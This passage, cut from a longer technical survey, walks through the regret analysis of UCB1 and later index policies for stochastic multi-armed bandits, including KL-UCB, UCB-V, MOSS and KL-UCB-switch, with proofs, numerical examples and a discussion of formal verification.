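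The exploration bonus is the Hoeffding margin $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with the error probability $\delta$ set to $t^{-4}$. The arm's true mean is therefore very unlikely to exceed the index, and the permitted error probability falls with each round.

In the running example, the arms have success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. If arm 1 returns 0 on its first play and arm 2 returns 1 every time, the greedy policy never plays arm 1 again.

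| Rounds so far | Arm 1: plays, average, index | Arm 2: plays, average, index | Next play | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 1.18 | 1, 1, 2.18 | arm 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1.48 | 2, 1, 2.05 | arm 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1.67 | 3, 1, 1.96 | arm 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1.79 | 4, 1, 1.90 | arm 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1.89 | 5, 1, 1.85 | arm 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2, 0.5, 1.89 | 5, 1, 1.88 | arm 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3, 0.67, 1.84 | 5, 1, 1.91 | arm 2 | |

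UCB1 returns to arm 1 in round 7. This is the latest it could return, because arm 2's average was already at its maximum of 1, and any reward of 0 from arm 2 would have lowered that arm's index. All the indices in the table are above 1, although no true mean can exceed 1. At this stage the bonuses are so large that UCB1 mostly evens out the number of plays.

An arm's bonus shrinks when UCB1 plays that arm and grows when it plays another. While an arm goes unplayed, its bonus grows without limit, so UCB1 never abandons an arm permanently, but the growth is very slow. If an arm has a bonus of 0.3 after 1,000 rounds and is never played again, its bonus reaches 0.6 only after $10^{12}$ rounds.

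### The theorem

Auer and colleagues proved that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of UCB1 satisfies

$$R_T \le 8\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a$$

at every horizon $T$ and for any number of arms from two upwards. The factor $1+\pi^2/3$ is about 4.29, so the second sum adds little. The gaps appear in the bound but not in the policy, which means that UCB1 adapts to easy and hard problems without knowing which it faces.

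Since regret is each arm's gap times its expected number of plays, it is enough to show that every inferior arm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

### The proof

Fix an inferior arm $a$. Write $\hat\mu_{a,s}$ for the average of its first $s$ rewards, $\hat\mu^*_s$ for the average of the best arm's first $s$ rewards, and $c_{t,s}=\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ for the bonus. Let $\ell$ be $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ rounded up to a whole number. The first $\ell$ plays of arm $a$ account for the main term of the bound. The rest of the proof shows that UCB1 rarely plays the arm after that.

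Suppose that after $t$ rounds the best arm has had $s$ plays and arm $a$ has had $s_a$, and that UCB1 now plays arm $a$. Then at least one of three things must be true:

1. The best arm looks much worse than it is: $\hat\mu^*_s \le \mu^* - c_{t,s}$.
2. Arm $a$ looks much better than it is: $\hat\mu_{a,s_a} \ge \mu_a + c_{t,s_a}$.
3. Arm $a$ has had too few plays: $s_a < 8\ln t/\Delta_a^2$.

To see why, suppose that all three are false. With at least $8\ln t/\Delta_a^2$ plays, arm $a$ has a bonus of at most half its gap, so $2c_{t,s_a}\le\Delta_a$. Then

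$$\hat\mu^*_s + c_{t,s} > \mu^* = \mu_a+\Delta_a \ge \mu_a + 2c_{t,s_a} > \hat\mu_{a,s_a}+c_{t,s_a}.$$

The left end is the best arm's index and the right end is arm $a$'s index. The best arm has the higher index, so UCB1 would not have played arm $a$.

The constant 8 arises because arm $a$'s average may be too high by one bonus and the index adds another, so the gap $\Delta_a$ has to cover two bonuses. That takes four times as many plays as covering one, which gives $4\times 2\ln t/\Delta_a^2 = 8\ln t/\Delta_a^2$.

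Once arm $a$ has had $\ell$ plays, it has had enough for every round up to $T$. Any further play therefore requires a misleading average from one of the two arms. For a fixed count $s$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the best arm's average is too low by

$$e^{-2s\,c_{t,s}^2} = e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4},$$

and the same bound holds for an average of arm $a$ that is too high.

The actual counts depend on earlier rewards, so Auer and colleagues allow for a failure at every possible pair of counts. After $t$ rounds there are at most $t^2$ pairs, and each contributes at most $2t^{-4}$, for a total of $2t^{-2}$. Adding over all rounds gives

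$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2t^{-2} = \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

So the expected number of plays after the first $\ell$ is at most $\pi^2/3$, however long the learner continues. Rounding up in the definition of $\ell$ adds at most 1, which completes the proof.

Some proofs miss the step about random counts. Ganesh (2019), in *Multi-armed Bandits*, uses the same three cases for policies with a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/(2n)}$, where UCB1 has $\alpha=4$. He states a logarithmic bound for every $\alpha>1$, but his proof applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average at a random count. Summing the failure probabilities over the possible counts gives $t^{1-\alpha}$ for each arm in round $t$, and the sum over rounds is finite only for $\alpha>2$. Smaller values need a sharper inequality. *Modeling Human Decision-making* includes a similar correction to the published proofs for its policies, which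 had treated the number of plays as independent of the rewards. The corrected version uses a tail bound by Garivier and Moulines.

### What the bound gives for two arms

The running example has one inferior arm with a gap of 0.1, so the theorem bounds the regret by $80\ln T + 0.43$. The table compares this bound with the regret from playing arm 2 in every round and with the Lai–Robbins formula.

| Rounds $T$ | UCB1 bound | Arm 2 in every round | Lai–Robbins formula |
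|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 553 | 100 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 921 | 10,000 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 100,000 | 31 |

No policy can have a regret above $0.1T$ here, because the worst choice loses only 0.1 per round. The theorem's bound exceeds $0.1T$ until about round 7,100, so it is uninformative before then. At 100,000 rounds, it guarantees that UCB1 loses less than a tenth of what the worst policy would. With a gap of 0.01, the bound would be uninformative until about 1.1 million rounds.

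The bound is about 35 times the Lai–Robbins formula. Auer and colleagues point out that their constant is worse. Since $\mathrm{KL}\ge 2\Delta^2$, the lower bound requires at most $1/(2\Delta^2)$ plays per unit of $\ln T$, while the theorem allows $8/\Delta^2$, so the ratio is always at least 16. It is higher in this example because the divergence between the two coins is $4.4\Delta^2$.

Part of the excess comes from the proof and part from the policy. If both averages equal their true means at 100,000 rounds, the two indices are equal when arm 2 has been played about 1,730 times, which gives a regret of about 173. By this rough estimate, the proof overstates UCB1's regret by a factor of five, and UCB1 plays arm 2 nearly seven times as often as the Lai–Robbins formula requires. Later index policies have smaller constants.

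### A bound that does not contain the gaps

The theorem's bound grows as a gap shrinks, even when the gap is too small to matter. At 100,000 rounds, an arm with a gap of 0.001 adds about 92,000 to the bound, although playing it in every round would add only 100 to the regret. Treating small and large gaps separately fixes this problem.

Choose a threshold $D$. The plays of all arms with gaps up to $D$ add up to at most $T$, so these arms together cost at most $DT$. Each arm with a larger gap costs at most $8\ln T/D$ plus its share of the constant term. Together this gives

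$$R_T \le DT + \frac{8K\ln T}{D} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a\Delta_a.$$

The first term rises with $D$ and the second falls. They are equal at $D=\sqrt{8K\ln T/T}$, and since no gap exceeds 1,

$$R_T \le 4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{KT\ln T} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)K.$$

This worst-case bound holds for every set of reward distributions between 0 and 1. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 8,600 and the threshold gap is about 0.043. A learner who knew that the gap was 0.1 could rely on the figure of 921 instead, but learners usually don't know the gap in advance.

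Every policy has regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem, so UCB1's worst-case regret is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that UCB1's worst-case regret exceeds the optimal rate by a logarithmic factor, so a better proof could not remove the extra factor entirely.

### What each step assumes

The three-way argument follows from arithmetic and the rule that UCB1 plays the arm with the highest index, so it uses no probability. The other steps use the assumptions about rewards.

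| Step of the proof | What it needs | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading average has probability at most $t^{-4}$ | Rewards lie in a known range of width 1 | Rewards range from 0 to 2 but the bonus stays the same |
| Each arm's average estimates one fixed mean | The expected next reward, given the arm's earlier rewards, is always $\mu_a$ | A headline attracts fewer clicks as the news gets older |
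| Regret equals gaps times plays | The recorded reward is the reward that counts | A site records clicks but wants satisfied readers |

The range matters because it appears in the exponent of Hoeffding's inequality. If rewards run from 0 to 2, the bound on each failure probability rises from $t^{-4}$ to $t^{-1}$. The sum over counts and rounds then grows without limit, so the proof gives no useful bound. A learner who knows the true range can divide every reward by its width before using UCB1, but the theorem does not help a learner who has to guess the range.

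The second requirement is weaker than the usual description of a stochastic bandit. Auer and colleagues remark that rewards need not be independent across arms, and that the rewards of a single arm need not be independent or identically distributed. The proof only adds up failure probabilities, which is valid whether or not the failures are related. Hoeffding's inequality also holds when each new reward has the same expected value given the arm's earlier rewards. For example, an arm could keep this conditional mean at 0.8 by paying 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise on odd-numbered plays, and exactly 0.8 on even-numbered plays.

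This condition excludes arms whose rewards come in good and bad spells. If a high reward makes the next high reward more likely, the conditional mean depends on recent rewards. The $t^{-4}$ bound then no longer follows, even if the long-run average is still 0.8.

The third requirement concerns what the theorem means more than its mathematics. UCB1 uses only the recorded numbers, and $\mu_a$ in the theorem is the mean of those numbers. If they measure the wrong thing, the bound still holds, but only for regret measured in those numbers.

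### UCB2, decreasing ε-greedy and UCB1-NORMAL

Auer and colleagues proved bounds for three more policies. The first, UCB2, reduces the leading constant by playing in blocks. When an arm has the highest index, UCB2 plays it for a whole block before comparing the arms again. After $r$ blocks an arm has had about $(1+\alpha)^r$ plays, where the user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For any horizon of at least $1/(2\Delta_a^2)$ for every inferior arm, the regret is at most

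$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)(1+4\alpha)\ln(2e\Delta_a^2T)}{2\Delta_a}+\frac{c_\alpha}{\Delta_a}\right).$$

With a small $\alpha$, the leading constant comes close to $1/(2\Delta_a)$, a sixteenth of UCB1's, but $c_\alpha$ becomes enormous. At $\alpha=0.001$, which Auer and colleagues used in their simulations, $c_\alpha$ is about $2.2\times10^{12}$ by their formula. In the running example at 100,000 rounds, the logarithmic part of the bound is about 43 and the part containing $c_\alpha$ is about 22 trillion. The theorem therefore provides no practical guarantee at that setting, although it describes UCB2 well in the limit.

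The second policy is a version of ε-greedy in which the exploration probability falls over time. In round $t$ it explores with probability $cK/(d^2t)$, or with probability 1 if that value is greater than 1, where $c$ is a tuning constant and $d$ must be no larger than the smallest positive gap. For $c>5$, Auer and colleagues bound the probability of choosing any given inferior arm in round $t$ by roughly $c/(d^2t)$. This kind of bound is stronger than the one in the UCB1 theorem because it applies to each late round separately, not just to the total.

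It also depends on knowing the gap. In the running example with $c=6$ and $d=0.1$, the policy plays at random for the first 1,200 rounds, and exploration alone adds about 325 to the regret by round 100,000. With a more cautious choice of $d=0.01$, the random phase lasts 100 times as long, so the policy would still be choosing at random at round 100,000. If $d$ is larger than the true gap, the theorem does not apply.

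UCB1-NORMAL is for normal rewards whose means and variances are both unknown. It replaces the fixed range in the bonus with an estimate of the variance from the arm's own rewards. Its regret is at most

$$256\ln T\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\Delta_a}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{2}+8\ln T\right)\sum_a\Delta_a,$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of arm $a$. For small gaps the lower bound has a constant of about 2 in place of 256. The proof also rests on two inequalities for the tails of the Student and chi-squared distributions, which Auer and colleagues could verify only numerically and stated as conjectures.

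### The simulations

The theorems left open how the policies compare in practice, so Auer and colleagues simulated them on seven problems in which every arm pays 0 or 1. Three problems have two arms, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.55 and 0.45. The other four have ten arms:

- one arm at 0.9 and nine at 0.6
- one arm at 0.9, three at 0.8, three at 0.7 and three at 0.6
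- one arm at 0.9 and nine at 0.8
- one arm at 0.55 and nine at 0.45

Each simulation lasted 100,000 rounds, and the plotted results are averages over 100 runs.

The comparison covers UCB2, decreasing ε-greedy and a variant called UCB1-TUNED. The variant replaces UCB1's bonus with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}\min\left\{\frac14,\,V_a\right\}},$$

where $V_a$ is the arm's sample variance plus a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_a}$. The cap of 1/4 is the largest variance that a reward between 0 and 1 can have. This bonus is at most about 35% of UCB1's, and smaller still for an arm with steady rewards and many plays. UCB1-TUNED did substantially better than plain UCB1 in essentially all the experiments.

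Decreasing ε-greedy had the lowest regret on most problems when Auer and colleagues tuned it well. It explores all arms equally often, so it did worse on two of the ten-arm problems, one with several levels of inferior arm and one with mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. UCB1-TUNED performed about as well as a well-tuned ε-greedy in most cases, and its results depended little on the variance of the rewards. UCB2 was always slightly worse than UCB1-TUNED.

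The setup favoured ε-greedy because Auer and colleagues gave it the true smallest gap as $d$ and searched for a good value of $c$ on each problem separately. No single value of $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance usually deteriorated quickly away from the best one. A learner facing a new problem does not know the gap and cannot repeat the experiment with different settings, so for that learner the results are a better argument for UCB1-TUNED than for ε-greedy.

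But Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for UCB1-TUNED, and the Lai–Robbins theorem rules out a logarithmic bound that holds for every pair of coins. On the pair with success probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the cap of 1/4 applies, and once the averages are accurate the bonus falls to the size of the gap after about $25\ln t$ plays of the weaker arm. A consistent policy needs about $50\ln T$ plays of that arm in almost every long run. UCB1-TUNED is therefore not consistent, and on some other pairs of coins its regret must grow as a power of $T$. The extra regret comes from runs in which the better arm starts badly and UCB1-TUNED rarely plays it for a very long time, and these runs are so rare that an average over 100 runs can easily miss them.

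### The common core of optimism proofs

Researchers have since built many policies that add a margin of error to each arm's estimated reward and play the arm with the highest total. In *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, Krishnamurthy (2025) reduces their regret proofs to one probabilistic condition and two short deterministic lemmas.

The condition is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an arm's estimate stays within a radius $r_a(m)$ of its true mean at every number of plays $m$ up to $T$. The radius has the form

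$$r_a(m)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{c_1\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $\sigma_a$ measures the noise and $c_1$ is a constant. The second term allows for inequalities that use the variance of the rewards as well as their range.

By the first lemma, the radius of an inferior arm falls below a quarter of its gap after $m_0$ plays, where $m_0$ is of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta_a^2$. By the second lemma, the arm is played after that only if its estimate or the best arm's estimate is wrong by at least a quarter of the gap. Krishnamurthy sets $\delta=1/(KT)$. The chance that any arm violates the condition is at most $1/T$, and a violation can add at most $T$ plays, so violations add at most one expected play.

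The last step needs a small correction, because even when the condition holds, the best arm's estimate can be wrong by a quarter of the gap if that arm has had few plays and its radius is wide. But whenever the condition holds, the best arm's index is at least $\mu^*$, however few plays it has had. The inferior arm's index is at most $\mu_a+2r_a(m)$, which is below $\mu^*$ once that arm has had $m_0$ plays. The policy therefore plays an arm other than the inferior one, and the conclusion still holds.

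If UCB1's bonus uses $\ln T$ in place of $\ln t$, the repaired argument again bounds the number of plays of arm $a$ by about $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$. This proof is shorter than the 2002 one because a single event covers the whole run, but the policy requires the horizon $T$ in advance. With $\ln t$, the early margins are too narrow for all of them to hold at once with probability $1-1/T$, so Auer and colleagues sum the failure probabilities round by round.

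Krishnamurthy applies the scheme to policies that estimate variances, share information between arms through a linear model, or handle heavy-tailed rewards by replacing the plain average with a more robust estimate. In each case, the hard part is proving the condition. The scheme does not cover rewards chosen by an adversary, worst-case bounds, or infinitely many arms. It also does not cover most problems in which the best arm changes with the context, because an arm then has no single gap.

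### Machine-checked versions

The logarithmic bound has been proved in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber formalise the interaction between a policy and its rewards and prove regret bounds for two policies, including UCB.

Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* gives the exact statement. The policy plays each arm once, then uses the bonus $\sqrt{2c\sigma^2\ln(t+1)/n_a}$, where the rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ and $c$ is any positive number. Each inferior arm contributes a leading term of $8c\sigma^2\ln(T+1)/\Delta_a$ to the bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2=1/4$, so setting $c=4$ gives UCB1 with $t+1$ in place of $t$ and a leading term of $8\ln(T+1)/\Delta_a$.

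The Lean theorem covers some rewards that the 2002 theorem does not, such as normal rewards with a known bound on their variance. But it requires each reward's distribution to depend only on the chosen arm, while the 2002 proof allows the distribution to change as long as the conditional mean stays fixed.

The formal proof has the same two parts as the one on paper. LeanBandits' *UCB algorithm* shows that if the averages of the best arm and the played arm are each off by no more than their bonuses, the played arm's gap is at most twice its bonus. LeanBandits' *Concentration inequalities* accounts for the random number of plays by adding up the probabilities of larger errors over every possible count.

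*Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2025) is a formalisation in another proof system, but it does not establish the result. Its final theorem assumes the bound on the failure probabilities instead of deriving it. The theorem also requires every arm, including the best one, to have a positive gap. The best arm's gap is zero by definition, so no bandit problem satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.

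## 2009 to 2026: index policies with smaller constants

In the running example, the 2002 theorem bounds UCB1's regret by about $80\ln T$, while the Lai–Robbins formula gives $2.25\ln T$. Later work closed this gap in steps. A better proof lowered UCB1's constant from 80 to 20, and a narrower bonus of the same form lowered it to 5. Reaching 2.25 required a bonus that depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

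### A better proof and a narrower bonus

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the bonus as $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/(2n_a)}$, so UCB1 has $\alpha=4$. The 2002 argument gives each inferior arm a leading term of $2\alpha\ln T/\Delta_a$. Garivier and Cappé changed two steps of that argument in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011), which reduced the term to about $\alpha\ln T/(2\Delta_a)$ for every $\alpha>1$.

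One change tightens the bound on plays of an inferior arm $a$. If the best arm's index is at least $\mu^*$, the policy plays arm $a$ only when arm $a$'s index is also at least $\mu^*$. Auer and colleagues allowed arm $a$'s average to be too high by a whole bonus, so the bonus had to fall to half the gap $\Delta_a$. But once the bonus has fallen to $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta_a$, another play requires an average that is too high by at least $\varepsilon\Delta_a$. After $s$ plays, this has probability at most $e^{-2s\varepsilon^2\Delta_a^2}$, and these probabilities add up to a number that does not grow with $T$. The bonus therefore has to fall only to about $\Delta_a$, which takes about a quarter of the plays.

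The other change is a tighter bound on the probability that the best arm's index falls below $\mu^*$. Auer and colleagues added up a failure probability of $t^{-\alpha}$ for each of the $t$ possible numbers of plays. This sum overestimates the probability of failure, because an arm's averages after 1,000 and 1,010 plays share most of their rewards and tend to be too low at the same time. Garivier and Cappé group the counts into slices of geometrically increasing size and bound the failure probability once per slice. This replaces the factor $t$ with one of order $(\ln t)^2$, so the sum over rounds is finite for every $\alpha>1$.

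UCB1's bound thus falls to $2\ln T/\Delta_a$, or $20\ln T$ in the example, with no change to the policy. Moving $\alpha$ from 4 towards 1 brings it to $5\ln T$. Garivier and Cappé prove this constant for the bonus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t+3\ln\ln t}{2n_a}}.$$

No constant below $1/(2\Delta_a)$ can hold for all coins, because the Lai–Robbins formula almost equals $\ln T/(2\Delta_a)$ when the success probabilities are close to 1/2. At round 10,000, the extra $3\ln\ln t$ adds 6.7 to a logarithm of 9.2. Garivier and Cappé recommend leaving it out, although their theorem then no longer applies. For normal rewards, *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* finds that the expected number of plays can follow the Lai–Robbins formula only if the bonus is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln T/n_a}$, which for $\sigma=1/2$ corresponds to $\alpha=1$.

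### UCB-V: using the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a reward between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. An arm whose rewards barely vary needs far fewer plays. UCB1-TUNED used this fact in 2002 without a proof. *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, gave the first analysis of expected regret for policies of this kind. Their policy, UCB-V, has the index

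$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2c\,s_a^2\ln t}{n_a}}+\frac{3c\ln t}{n_a},$$

where $s_a^2$ is the sample variance of the arm's rewards and $c$ is usually 1.2. The last term protects against a misleading variance estimate. An arm that returns 1 on its first three plays has a sample variance of zero, but its mean could still be 0.8.

Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, give the regret bound as

$$10\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\Delta_a}+2\right)\ln T$$

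for rewards between 0 and 1. Only the variances of the inferior arms appear in it. For an arm with a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is $30\ln T$, compared with $200\ln T$ from the improved analysis of UCB1. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) still uses UCB-V for problems with low variance.

In the running example, arm 2 has a variance of 0.16 and the UCB-V bound is $36\ln T$, which is worse than the improved bound for UCB1, largely because of the last term in UCB-V's index. Garivier and Cappé point out that this term never becomes negligible for an inferior arm, because $n_a$ grows only in proportion to $\ln t$. Once the averages and variances are accurate, UCB-V's bonus for arm 2 shrinks to the size of the gap after about $97\ln t$ plays, compared with $38\ln t$ without the last term. Reducing $c$ to fix this is unsafe because, according to *PAC-Bayesian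 aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), values below 1 make regret grow as a power of $T$ for some reward distributions.

### KL-UCB: using the shape of the distribution

KL-UCB replaces the Hoeffding margin with one based on KL divergence. Its index is the largest $q$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$n_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le \ln t+3\ln\ln t.$$

Suppose an arm has an average of 0.8 after 100 plays and the learner has reached round 10,000. The KL-UCB index without its $\ln\ln t$ term is 0.93, the Hoeffding index with $\alpha=1$ is 1.01, and the UCB1 index is 1.23. Flips of a coin with a success probability near 1 vary little, so 100 plays are strong evidence against a value such as 0.95, and the KL divergence accounts for this.

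Replacing $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ by $2(p-q)^2$ and solving for $q$ gives the Hoeffding index. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) therefore treats UCB as KL-UCB with a quadratic divergence. Since $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, KL-UCB always has the better guarantee.

The formula is built for coins, but it is valid for any rewards between 0 and 1. The function $e^{\lambda x}$ is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is $1-x+xe^{\lambda}$. Taking expectations gives

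$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]\le 1-\mu+\mu e^{\lambda}$$

for any reward $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$. The right side is the exact value for a coin with success probability $\mu$. Tail bounds of this exponential type that hold for coins therefore hold for every other reward in the range.

For any $\varepsilon>0$, Garivier and Cappé prove that the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at most

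$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}+C_1\ln\ln T+\frac{C_2(\varepsilon)}{T^{\beta(\varepsilon)}}.$$

For coins, the leading term matches the Lai–Robbins bound, which is $2.25\ln T$ in the running example. The index closely resembles Lai's from 1987, but it adds an explicit finite-time bound and a guarantee for all bounded rewards, and it does not require knowing the horizon.

The improvement is larger when success probabilities are low, as with clicks on advertisements. One of Garivier and Cappé's test problems has a best arm at 0.1 and nine others, three each at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The leading terms add up to about $17\ln T$ for KL-UCB and $65\ln T$ for the Hoeffding index with $\alpha=1$. In 50,000 simulated runs of 20,000 rounds, KL-UCB's average regret was about equal to the Lai–Robbins lower bound. KL-UCB also had lower regret than the Hoeffding index on the 0.9/0.8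 pair, but by less than the factor of two expected from the constants.

KL-UCB uses only an arm's average, so it can be far from optimal for rewards other than 0 and 1. If arm 2's reward is always 0.8, KL-UCB plays it about $22.5\ln T$ times, although the lower bound for the class of all rewards between 0 and 1 is only $1.44\ln T$. In a simulation with truncated exponential rewards, Garivier and Cappé found KL-UCB clearly suboptimal. A version with the divergence for exponential rewards, $x/y-1-\ln(x/y)$, did much better. A learner that doesn't know the family of reward distributions can use empirical KL-UCB, which computes $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ from all of an arm's observed rewards.

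### The worst-case lower bound

The constants above describe regret on a fixed problem as $T$ grows, whereas in the worst-case lower bound the problem can depend on $T$. For every policy, every $K\ge 2$ and every $T$, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 on which the policy's regret is at least $\min\{\sqrt{KT},T\}/20$.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof starts with $K$ identical coins of success probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and raises one of them to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. With identical coins, an arm receives $T/K$ plays on average. For small $\varepsilon$, the evidence from so few plays can raise the better coin's share of the rounds by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$, averaged over which coin is raised. Every other round loses $\varepsilon$, so for at least one choice of the better coin

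$$R_T\gtrsim \varepsilon T\left(1-\frac1K-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right).$$

With two arms, the right side is largest at $\varepsilon=0.35/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2T}/16$. The hardest gap is about 0.0035 at 10,000 rounds and 0.00035 at a million. This $\sqrt{T}$ growth is compatible with logarithmic regret because the gap of any one problem stays fixed as $T$ grows.

### MOSS: removing the extra logarithm

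UCB1's worst-case bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 with a policy called MOSS (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case). Its index is

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_a}\ln_+\frac{T}{Kn_a}},$$

where $\ln_+$ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. The bonus disappears once an arm has had $T/K$ plays. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that happens at 5,000 plays, where UCB1 would still add 0.06 in the last round. As Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, explain, the learner cannot afford more than about $T/K$ plays of each inferior arm when the gaps are of order $\sqrt{K/T}$. For larger gaps, cancelling the bonus this late does little harm.

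Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018) prove in *KL-UCB-switch* that MOSS's regret is at most $17\sqrt{KT}+K-1$. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 7,600, compared with 8,600 for UCB1, so the proved improvement is modest at ordinary horizons.

MOSS also has a weaker gap-dependent guarantee. Up to a numerical constant, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give it as

$$\frac{K}{\Delta_{\min}}\ln\frac{T\Delta_{\min}^2}{K},$$

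where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive gap. The bound treats every arm as if it were the hardest. With ten arms, one gap of 0.01 and eight of 0.5, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1,000, while the sum of $1/\Delta_a$ is 116.

### Policies that are optimal in both senses

Ménard and Garivier combined the two ideas in KL-UCB++, the first policy proved to attain both the Lai–Robbins constant and the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate. Its index is the largest $q$ for which

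$$n_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le\ln_+\left(\frac{T}{Kn_a}\left(1+\ln_+^2\frac{T}{Kn_a}\right)\right).$$

Using the KL divergence gives the optimal constant of $\ln T$ for a fixed problem. As in MOSS, the right side of the inequality that defines the index falls to zero once an arm has been played $T/K$ times. The theorem covers one-parameter exponential families with bounded variance. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the worst-case regret is at most $38\sqrt{KT}+K$. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bounds still hold, but the constant of $\ln T$ is no longer optimal.

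Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues extended the result to all rewards between 0 and 1. KL-UCB-switch starts with the empirical KL-UCB index, the largest $q$ for which

$$n_a\,\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\hat\nu_a,q)\le\ln_+\frac{T}{Kn_a},$$

where $\hat\nu_a$ is the distribution of the rewards observed from arm $a$. After $(T/K)^{1/5}$ plays of an arm, rounded down, the policy switches to the MOSS index for that arm. Its regret is at most $23\sqrt{KT}+K-1$ on every problem, and each inferior arm receives at most

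$$\frac{\ln T-\ln\ln T}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)}+O(1)$$

expected plays when $\mu^*$ is strictly between 0 and 1. A version that does not need the horizon has a worst-case constant of 44 in place of 23.

The early switch makes the asymptotic result a poor guide to ordinary horizons. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the policy uses the KL index for only the first five plays of an arm. In the running example, the switching threshold exceeds $22.5\ln T$ only after about $5\times10^{14}$ rounds. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues therefore used an exponent of 8/9 in their simulations, which moves the switch to about 1,900 plays at round 10,000. They also suspected that KL-UCB might attain the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate without a switch, but they could not prove it. Their suspicion came from simulations in which its regret divided by $\sqrt{KT}$ stayed fairly stable.

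### A finite-time bound for Lai's 1987 index

Lai's index already reduced the bonus as an arm's number of plays approached the horizon, more than twenty years before MOSS. Ren and Zhang analysed it in 2024 for normal rewards, in the form

$$\hat\mu_a+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\max\{1,\ln(T'/n_a)\}}{n_a}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a known upper limit on the standard deviation and $T'=T-K$. They proved that the regret after one initial play of each arm is at most

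$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_a}\left(2L\left(\frac{T'\Delta_a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+1+\epsilon_a\right),$$

where $L(x)$ is slightly smaller than $\ln x$ for large $x$. The remainder $\epsilon_a$ is never more than 14.8 and tends to zero as $T'$ grows.

The leading constant is optimal for standard deviation $\sigma$, and the bound depends on $T'\Delta_a^2/\sigma^2$ instead of $T'$ alone, which helps when gaps are small. With $\sigma=0.4$, a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds, the bound is about 410, compared with about 510 for Ren and Zhang's bound for the simpler index with $\ln T'$ in the bonus. With a gap of 0.1 at the same horizon, the simpler index has a slightly better guarantee, because the allowance of 14.8 outweighs the reduction from the smaller logarithm.

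### UCB-min: arms with unequal variances

UCB-V is better than UCB1 for arms with low-variance rewards but can be worse for others, and one problem may contain both kinds. UCB-min, published in 2026, computes both bonuses for each arm and adds the smaller one to the arm's average observed reward. The resulting index is still a valid upper confidence bound because it can fall below the arm's true mean only if the UCB1 or UCB-V index does.

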